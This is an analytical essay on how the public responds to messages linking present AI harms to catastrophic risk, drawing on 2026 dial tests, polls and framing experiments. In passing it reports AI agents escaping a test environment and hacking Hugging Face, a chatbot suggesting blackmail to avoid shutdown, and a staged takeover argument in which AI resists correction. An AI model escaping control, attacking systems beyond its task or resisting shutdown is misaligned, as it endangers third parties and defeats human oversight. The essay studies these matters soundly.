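Some people who accept a campaigner's claims about present AI harms will not accept the further claim about catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, a research firm tested a script that linked the two. Conservatives found the link plausible only after the script cited a real case of AI agents escaping a company's control. This is the closest existing evidence on how people react to a linked message, but it comes from focus groups. Most other evidence on whether people believe warnings or suspect hype is about messages that discuss catastrophe alone.

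### The dial tests of summer 2026

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show their reactions. Round 1 took place on 28 and 29 July, and Round 2 on 13 and 20 August. By Round 2 the script had four parts:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
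2. An emerging problem, the attack on Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI threatens humanity by itself.
4. Government action, such as testing AI systems for risks and requiring a way to switch them off in a crisis.

Engagious had expected that a speaker who began with familiar problems would earn enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones, but in Round 1 starting this way wasn't enough. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

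Before Round 2, more details emerged about a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to the brief account in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of this incident and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants stopped treating the future problems as implausible fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

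The difference between rounds suggests that the choice of present harm matters a great deal. Participants could care about harms to jobs and children without seeing why either would lead to an AI catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident was itself a small loss of control, so participants had less to infer.

### What else changed between the rounds

The summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't check how large the "sizable" effect was. There was also no control group, and Round 2 came after two more weeks of AI news, so the August participants might have found catastrophe more plausible regardless of the script.

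The script changed in several ways at once, too. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and said instead that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. More importantly, it removed the executives when it added the incident. Conservatives may have been responding partly to the absence of three people they distrusted. A proper experiment would test all four combinations, as in this example with invented plausibility ratings out of 100:

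| | Without the incident | With the incident |
|---|---|---|
| With the executives' warnings | 35 (like Round 1) | 47 |
| Without the executives' warnings | 40 | 52 (like Round 2) |

Here the rating rises by 17 points between rounds, but only 12 of those points come from the incident, and the other five come from leaving out the executives. Engagious tested only two of the four combinations, so its results can't separate the two effects.

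The Round 2 script also admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction or Hollywood. Participants responded with examples such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look fictional, but Engagious suggests that the admission gave people a familiar reference point. The admission may also have helped because a speaker who raises the obvious objection first seems less likely to be hiding something, but nobody has tested its effect separately.

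Engagious also tested a script that promised great benefits from AI, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. A better-written opposing script, or one that attacked the speaker's motives, might have weakened the safety message more.

### Do the autumn polls agree?

No message test from autumn 2026 seems to repeat the comparison between executives and a real incident. Several polls measured similar beliefs, but they can't show which argument produced the answers.

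Polls show that many conservatives take the risk seriously. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September, soon after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Grouped by their 2024 vote, 61% of people on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same week in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. An even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others, and views did not closely follow party.

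An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos gives less reason to think that one incident will make extinction believable. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans, including majorities in each party, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). So at least 40% of the public saw a high risk of the kind of danger the Hugging Face incident illustrates, but not of extinction.

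The gap between the two polls is smaller than it appears from their headline figures. If we leave out people who told Politico the risk was only moderate, 37% remain, which is close to the other poll's 33%.

The claim that humans could lose control of AI assumes less than the claim that AI could cause extinction, and it seems to have wider appeal. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten US adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can want this as a precaution without believing that AI is likely to escape human control.

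### The case that doom sells

The hype charge is stronger when it accepts that AI executives believe their own warnings than in its simplest form, which says they don't. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Companies that hope to be worth a trillion dollars need investors to think they have the most powerful technology in history, and a product that could end civilisation also sounds powerful enough to handle routine office work such as email.

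Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also accepts that the speakers are sincere. It calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In its account, AI companies use the danger to justify their existence, arguing that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. A more frightening forecast therefore strengthens the case for funding the conscientious company.

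Warnings about the distant future may also cost companies little. In 2023 a law professor argued in Flux that companies would have to spend heavily to fix biased systems or limit the damage to workers and the environment, whereas "mitigating extinction" might mean a few vague white papers and workshops. This objection is weaker against a linked message that also demands action on the present harm, because a company gains little from a campaign that begins by requiring it to make its chatbots safe for children.

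Slowing AI down could protect the leading companies from competition. The investor Michael Burry called their proposals for a slowdown "self-serving" because Chinese and open-source developers are catching up. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* presents this as an allegation and notes that Anthropic has warned about catastrophe for years.

People in the industry make the same accusation against each other. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its cybersecurity tool, Altman called the decision "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted that too, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Starting with job losses doesn't necessarily protect a speaker from this charge. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) counts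 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang among those critics, and Huang also calls the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous".

#### Paid messengers

Campaigners have paid some of the people who warn about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for its own YouTube videos in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

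Campaigners have an ordinary reason to pay creators, who have audiences that most charities lack. But a viewer who discovers the payment may wonder whether the creator believes the message. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He added that he takes all the competing views seriously and wants his audience to hear them.

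The competition for views also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety. One of them, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down, initially flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The view count doesn't measure how many people believed the video or felt misled by it.

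### How well do the replies work?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three replies:

- **Independent experts are worried too.** In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.
- **The warnings came before the companies.** Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology.
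- **A plot like this would be a very stupid one.** Telling people that your product might kill them is an odd way to sell it.

The survey is the most useful reply to the charge of hype, because people who own no shares in an AI company have less reason to promote one. But it does not show that experts expect disaster soon. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A researcher could agree with that and still put the long-run chance of extinction at 10%.

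Amodei's early warnings are good evidence that he believes what he says, but they don't rebut Serazio or Jacobin, who never denied his sincerity. Someone who sincerely thinks AI is enormously powerful may be more likely to start an AI company, and then each warning they give also promotes the company.

The third reply has some support. Fast Company argues that doom has been a poor brand strategy, and cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But a company can become less popular with the public and still impress investors, the audience Burry has in mind. A better test would be whether AI companies raise money more easily after they issue a warning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, as described earlier, found no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment.

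Burry's version of the claim that the warnings are marketing is hard to test. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because safety questions made it an "ill-advised moment". The delay looks like a drawback of the warnings for OpenAI, but Burry treats it as another way to make the technology seem powerful. If selling shares and postponing a sale both count as evidence of marketing, it is unclear what would count against the claim.

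Political spending also complicates the charge. Campaign funds backed by OpenAI and Meta attack AI safety campaigners as "doomers", which would be strange if those campaigners were promoting OpenAI. But the same funds say the campaigners' favoured rules would help Anthropic, which received early investment from some of the AI safety movement's biggest donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that campaigners are trying to help AI companies but sees a real risk that many are too close to those companies.

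An executive's warning about AI catastrophe can be profitable and still be true. But listeners who can't judge the technical argument have to rely on the speaker, and the speaker's interests are a fair reason for caution. Claims about an incident that other people can investigate depend less on the speaker's word, which may be why Round 2 went better.

### Who delivers the warning

Engagious found liberals more willing than conservatives to believe the executives, but it would be risky to conclude that liberals generally trust AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes mostly left-leaning AI critics who responded to the September warnings by saying the industry was just trying to scare people. Those critics follow AI closely and may be unlike the liberals in a focus group.

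Someone who gives up money to issue a warning is harder to accuse of selling something. Coxon probably lost millions of dollars in equity by resigning, according to Alexander, and Kokotajlo risked $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Coxon anticipated the accusation and said in his resignation post that the warning was "not a marketing stunt".

Resigning at a personal loss is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for treating Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, as an authority because he had helped to build the technology. Talking Points Memo adds that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin. An engineer may understand how an AI system behaves without knowing, for example, how hard it is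 to cause a pandemic.

Whether people believe the link also depends on what they already know. At the Harvard event on AI extinction described earlier, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The groups were small and self-selected, but the result suggests that newcomers can find catastrophe believable after hearing a long argument, even one that doesn't start from a present harm.

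No published experiment seems to have measured whether a linked message makes people trust the speaker less or feel manipulated. Zhang's Chinese experiment varied the source of its messages but did not test linked messages. A researcher could give everyone the same linked text and randomly attribute it to a parent, an executive, a former employee or a paid creator. Participants would say whether they found the speaker honest and the text manipulative, and whether they would believe the speaker's next claim about AI.

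Népszava's *Átveheti az internet feletti hatalmat az AI akár 6-12 hónapon belül* reports that Amodei used the Hugging Face attack as an example in his September essay calling for a slowdown. If listeners come to associate it with his company's campaign, the attack may lose some of the credibility it had in August, when most of Engagious's participants were first hearing about it.

### Which connections hold up as arguments?

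A present harm is evidence for a larger risk only if we would be more likely to see the harm in a world where the larger risk is real. Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief that developers cannot reliably control how AI systems behave. The rule for updating that belief is:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the harm if control is hard ÷ chance of the harm if control is easy)

A 20% belief means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The chances below are invented:

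| Present harm | Chance if control is hard | Chance if control is easy | New belief that control is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot keeps doing what its developers trained it not to do | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Someone makes an abusive deepfake | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Employers replace staff with AI | 60% | 75% | 17% |

The chatbot's behaviour strengthens the listener's belief that AI is hard to control, because such behaviour should be rarer if developers know how to prevent it. The deepfake doesn't affect that belief, since the software did what its user wanted. Job loss may be slight evidence against it, because an employer has more reason to replace people with AI that reliably follows instructions.

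The chatbot example is evidence that AI is hard to control only if the developers tried to prevent the behaviour. If a company never trained its chatbot to handle suicidal users safely, or rewarded it for keeping them talking, the resulting harm is still alarming, but it is evidence of the company's negligence.

Even a real failure of control supports only part of the case for catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the usual argument in stages: developers struggle to specify what they want, AI systems adopt useful intermediate goals such as staying switched on, their abilities then grow very quickly, they resist correction, and eventually people can't stop them. A disobedient chatbot is evidence for the first stage. The Hugging Face incident supports more of the argument, since the agents attacked an outside target without being told to, but it does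 not show that AI can improve itself rapidly or overpower humanity. OpenAI was also testing the agents' hacking abilities, so a sceptic could say they took an assigned task too far.

Jacobin objects that a language model has no goals of its own, so its misbehaviour can't reveal a hidden wish to survive. A communicator can avoid much of this dispute by not saying what the system "wanted" and saying instead that the developers failed to prevent the behaviour, which is true whether or not the system has goals. But Jacobin is right that one unwanted behaviour doesn't prove that a system will develop further goals, and the later stages of the argument depend on it developing them.

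Deepfakes are better evidence for the "same capability" connection because they show that people will misuse a powerful tool and that existing safeguards don't always stop them. This supports a warning about criminals or governments using stronger AI, which is a different route to catastrophe from an AI takeover. The comparison is still imperfect, because building a weapon capable of mass killing takes much more than software and the little expertise needed to fake a video.

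Job loss fits the "same cause" connection best, but the argument is fairly weak because competition has also pushed employers to adopt many harmless technologies. The speaker therefore needs separate evidence that AI companies are cutting corners on safety. Job loss is more relevant to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can't easily take them back. Many people already find something like this plausible. In the October ABC poll, 62% of respondents, including 55% of Republicans, saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make their own decisions without AI.

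A rule connects present harms to catastrophic risk only if it helps with both. An age limit for companion chatbots, for instance, might protect children but wouldn't help keep a more powerful system under control. Even when a rule would help with both, that isn't evidence that catastrophe is more likely.

A side-by-side mention gives no reason at all, so many listeners will simply hear a familiar problem followed by an alarming prediction.

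### What a weak link may cost

People in the dial tests checked claims against their own experience. The claim that AI makes people dumber failed with users who didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although concern about children's education was widespread. A worker who has lost a job to scheduling software could similarly ask what that has to do with human extinction.

In the mildest case, the worker rejects the prediction of catastrophe but stays concerned about jobs. Something like this seems to have happened in Round 1, when people supported the proposed rules despite their doubts about catastrophe. In a worse case, the worker would decide that the speaker is exploiting the job losses and stop listening. In the worst case, the worker would also doubt the facts about the job losses, which could hurt groups that never mentioned extinction.

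Researchers could find out how common each reaction is by showing one group a strong link between a present harm and catastrophic risk, another a weak link, and a third only the present harm. If the weak link undermines more than the catastrophic claim, the second group should trust the speaker less than the third group does, or be less likely to believe that the present harm happened.

Some of the drawbacks may also extend beyond the audience. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the opposing AI camps has polarised the field. She says policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

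## Does linking raise support for policies aimed at catastrophe?

People can accept that today's chatbot failures are signs of a larger danger without wanting a law to address it. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a message linking present harms to catastrophe raises support for a policy aimed specifically at catastrophe. Several have measured support for regulation after people read only about present harms, and one has measured it after people read only about catastrophe.

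### Three kinds of policy

| Kind of policy | Examples | What might make someone support it |
|---|---|---|
| Serves both concerns | Tests before release, reports of serious incidents, independent audits | Worry about present harms, about catastrophe or about both |
| Aimed at a present harm | Age limits on companion chatbots, bans on abusive deepfakes | Worry about that harm |
| Aimed at catastrophe | A pause in developing the most powerful systems, limits on superintelligence | Mostly worry about catastrophe, though a worker might want a pause to protect jobs |

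People with different worries can back the same bill, which gives campaigners good reason to ask for policies that serve both concerns. It also means that support for such a policy can't show that a link worked. A parent who reads the linked chatbot message and then supports safety tests may be thinking only of teenagers. Support for the petition in the Social Change Lab's trial is just as hard to interpret, because the petition called for AI regulation in general. In the dial tests by Engagious, conservatives and liberals both found a script that ran from current problems to future catastrophe a compelling case for safety rules, but their approval doesn't show which danger persuaded them.

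Whether a rule serves both concerns depends on its details. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon. A duty to report incidents involving products on sale wouldn't cover an accident inside a developer's lab. Voters who want testing only to protect their children might be satisfied with a bill that has no provisions on catastrophic risk.

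A researcher could deal with this by asking about all three kinds of policy. In this example, the percentages in favour are invented:

| Message | Tests before release | Age limit on chatbots | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm only | 84 | 75 | 40 |
| Side by side | 86 | 75 | 44 |
| Linked | 87 | 75 | 49 |

The sentence linking the two risks raises support for a pause by five points but support for tests by only one. It doesn't change support for the age limit, which suggests that it doesn't simply make people more supportive of AI laws in general. A researcher who asked only about tests would probably conclude that linking the risks had no effect.

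### Little room to rise

Support for tests barely rises in the example partly because it starts so high. Support for regulation is also high in real surveys, which leaves little room for it to rise. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that 85% of UK adults in December 2025 wanted strong laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to trust companies. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

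If 85% of people already support a policy, a message can raise support by at most 15 points. A very good message that won over a fifth of the people who don't yet agree would raise support to 88%, and a study would need about 2,030 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If support had started at 50%, the same message would raise it to 60%, and about 385 people per group would be enough. A null result on a popular policy may therefore only mean that the study was too small.

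How much room support has to rise also depends on the question. Stone's 85% comes from a choice between two statements, but he also asked how important it was for the government to create strong AI laws. One version of that question added a phrase unrelated to catastrophe, "rather than relying on technology from the United States", which raised support by ten points nationally. The effect was largest among those he calls Alarmed Populists, at least 94% of whom had already chosen strong laws over trusting companies. In that group, the share who called the laws important minus the share who called them unimportant rose from 41 points to 74. The figures for a single group have a wide margin of error, but they suggest that people who already agree with a law can come to care more about it.

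Where most people already support a policy, a message may do more to raise the issue's priority and prompt action than to change opinions. Stone notes that voters have strong views on regulating AI but don't see it as a priority of its own. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found an even bigger gap between opinion and action. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% went to the website and signed. A linked message could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't change opinion polls, provided it got more supporters to sign.

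### What the framing experiments found

A framing experiment varies which side of an issue a text emphasises and measures how readers respond. Four of them tested messages about AI's present or near-term harms and included questions about policy:

- Battiston and colleagues wrote statements for a fictitious politician. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
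- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used short texts about AI's energy use, which they attributed to either a scientist or a journalist.
- A US experiment on media framing, run in May 2024, used a mock news article of 405 words about risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education.
- FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a project with 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in survey experiments. It tested 32 short messages, mostly about biased AI and who should be responsible for preventing harm.

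| Experiment | Policy question | Effect of the message about harm | Any policy aimed at catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues (11,418 people) | Should politicians intervene on AI and automation? | +6.7 percentage points | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues (2,142 people) | Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100 | No |
| Mock news article (3,165 people) | Importance of federal regulation of AI development | +0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7 | No |
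| FrameWorks Institute (7,867 people) | Data limits, audits, new regulators and a conditional halt | None in the methods supplement, where the results concern understanding of AI | No, though the halt resembles a pause |

These results show that messages about present harms can raise support for regulation slightly. The evidence from Brodeur and colleagues is the least secure because their P value of 0.027 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. They registered that prediction in advance, so the choice is defensible, but a two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

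The FrameWorks survey included a question about stopping companies' use and development of AI until an independent assessment had dealt with all concerns. The assessment would examine human rights and the treatment of vulnerable people, so someone could support the halt without thinking of catastrophe. A researcher could easily misread that support as concern about catastrophe, because the halt resembles the pause that people worried about extinction want.

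Two other results relate more closely to catastrophic risk. After reading about AI's energy use, people in the study by Brodeur and colleagues rated AI's likely effect on humanity 10.5 points lower on the 200-point scale. Concern about energy use may have carried over to catastrophic risk, although readers could have been thinking of climate change rather than a loss of control. Readers of the mock news article agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications. Someone who holds that view might welcome a pause, but the article discussed problems such as errors in health care, and the researchers did not ask about a pause.

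In an earlier experiment, some participants read a one-sentence warning that AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read it and 58% among those who didn't. The warning mentioned disruption and extinction together without explaining how disruption might lead to extinction, and a single sentence is a weak test.

#### Support without action

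Battiston and colleagues also found that all three of their statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage. Reading a politician's statement about AI may make people want the government to do something, whatever the statement predicts. Comparing readers with a control group that reads nothing can't separate this effect from the effect of the prediction itself.

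Overall, the political statements reduced engagement with the petitions. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three percentage points less willing to sign than those who read nothing. The researchers think this may help explain why politicians avoid the subject. The statements sounded like campaign speeches, though, so a message from a parent or a former employee might have a different effect.

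#### A definition that calms people down

Good advice for talking about AI bias could make it harder to deliver a message that links bias to catastrophic risk. The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no human awareness or consciousness. In its interviews and focus groups, this definition seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI might take over, and they began to talk about AI as something humans can control. The institute considers this a success because it wants people to pay attention to biased systems and the policies that could fix them.

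When a speaker tries to connect bias to a catastrophe, the same definition could remove the audience's reason to worry about the catastrophe. The evidence is limited, since the focus groups had only 36 participants and the interviews compared people's answers before and after they read the definition, with no control group. A speaker could accept that AI isn't conscious and explain that a system can still do things its developers failed to prevent. Nobody seems to have tested whether that explanation restores the concern.

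### The British message about runaway AI

One of the five messages in Stone's dial tests was about catastrophe. It called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now against "runaway risks". The other four were about copyright, an independent regulator, workers and economic growth. Participants turned a dial as they listened and then rated how persuasive each message was.

Ten seconds in, the runaway-risk message averaged 53.9 out of 100, while the other four were all above 61. After people had time to think, it scored 70.4, fourth behind copyright (75.4), the regulator (72.7) and workers (72.2) but ahead of growth (67.1). People may need longer to accept a warning about catastrophe than a dial test usually gives them.

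Stone concludes that discussions of long-term risk should begin with something present and specific, such as a data centre in the listener's town. This is an argument for linking, but he didn't test such a message. His five messages also differed in many ways besides how distant the danger was. In the same survey, 32% of people were extremely concerned about AI taking control of nuclear weapons and 30% about AI creating biological weapons, compared with 29% for AI replacing low-paid jobs. The message about "runaway risks" may have done poorly because these are hard to picture, in which case naming a particular catastrophe might help as much as naming a present harm.

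Listeners also seemed to respond to a clear remedy in the regulator message. Every group's score rose by 11 to 18 points while the speaker described a body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. Those powers could address both present-day harms and catastrophic risk, so the rise doesn't show which danger listeners had in mind.

Stone also asked people to choose between trusting companies to manage safety and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. The lead for government powers grew from 57 points to 62 after people saw information about how favourably the public views AI companies. No comparison group answered twice without seeing the information, so answering twice may explain the change.

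### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford did include a question about a policy aimed mainly at catastrophe, but none of its messages linked catastrophic risk to present-day harms. It randomly assigned about 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

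The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

The articles affected the two policies differently:

- **A federal regulator.** All three articles raised support for an agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, which seems to explain part of its effect.
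- **A six-month pause.** The fearful article did most to raise support for a pause on certain AI development. People who felt more fear were more supportive, and people who felt more hope were less so.

So a warning about catastrophe can raise support for a policy aimed at catastrophe without mentioning a present harm. A linked message has to raise support by more than that to justify its extra length and the risk of looking opportunistic. The results also suggest that campaigners should choose a policy before they choose a tone. Describing how well safety tests work might help a campaign for a regulator but weaken one for a pause, because a reassured listener may see less need to stop development.

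These findings need confirmation. Each tone had only one article, and the articles differed in more than emotion. The researcher randomised which article people read, not how they felt, so the claims about fear and hope are less secure than the comparisons between groups. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

### From a narrow law to a broad one

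Perhaps voters don't need to support a catastrophe policy at the start. Campaigners could first win a law against a visible harm, and legislators could widen it later. The UK's Online Safety Act is the main example.

Molly Russell was a British teenager who died after seeing large amounts of harmful material online. Her father campaigned against the way Instagram's algorithm had promoted it, and a coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. Public discussion moved from harmful posts to the design of the platforms. The resulting Online Safety Act gave platforms duties to moderate content and check users' ages. It also allowed ministers to add priority offences and the regulator, Ofcom, to extend its codes of practice, both without a new act of Parliament.

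The law has kept expanding despite serious opposition. The government extended it to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make intimate deepfakes, and in March 2026 gained a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of online service. Reform UK calls the law censorship, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament debated and rejected repeal. Users can still avoid the law's age checks with software that hides their location.

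This shows that a law can expand beyond the case that inspired it, but all the additions deal with harm to people who use online services or appear in images on them. A system that escaped control inside a developer's lab could cause a disaster before the public had ever used it. To cover that risk, Parliament would have to regulate how companies build and test their models, a much bigger step than adding chatbots to a law about social media.

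Supporters of this strategy reply that both kinds of law need many of the same measures, such as testing, incident reports and independent oversight. An online essay making this case describes the overlap as its least proven claim. These measures would help only if the regulator had the staff and legal powers to examine dangerous capabilities as well as harmful content.

Laws that grew are also easier to remember than campaigns that stalled. California passed its privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, voters later strengthened it, and about 20 other states have copied it. But the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, led to huge protests and no federal gun-control law. California dealt with catastrophic AI risk through a separate law, SB 53, instead of widening its chatbot law, SB 243.

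Ministers and Parliament extended the Online Safety Act, and they could do so without persuading the public that Instagram and chatbots were part of the same danger. None of this is therefore evidence about either linked or separate messages.

### What if the visible problem goes away?

A law that makes chatbots safer for teenagers might instead end the demand for anything stronger. Parents would have what they asked for, and politicians could say they had dealt with AI.

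Single-action bias gives this objection some support. In Weber's example, farmers who could store grain took fewer other precautions. But those farmers were protecting their own crops, and a voter's demand for laws may not work the same way. Some of the farmers may also have acted sensibly, since a full grain store reduces the need for insurance. Taking fewer precautions is a bias only if the remaining danger still justifies another one.

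Someone who wanted AI safety tests only because of suicides linked to chatbots has no reason to keep campaigning once the suicides stop, and makes no psychological error by stopping. A person who also came to fear losing control of AI still has a reason to campaign, but might feel that a law on chatbots had dealt with the problem. A linked message could help keep the first person's support by supplying a second reason to campaign, but might do nothing for the second person.

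COVID-19 is a worrying precedent. The pandemic led to an international agreement and stronger health regulations, but political interest faded as life returned to normal, and governments moved money elsewhere. The Online Safety Act is a more encouraging precedent, because pressure to protect children online continued after it passed. But new harms kept appearing, so the problem stayed visible.

An experiment could test the objection. Half the participants would read about chatbot harms alone, and half would read the linked message. Some people in each half would then imagine that the government had just passed a strict chatbot law, and everyone would say whether they supported limits on the most powerful systems. Suppose that, among people who did not imagine the law, support was 50% for those who read only about chatbots and 54% for those who read the linked message, and that among people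 who did imagine it, support was 40% and 52%. The link would then have added four points to support without the imagined law, but twelve when the law made the chatbot problem seem solved.
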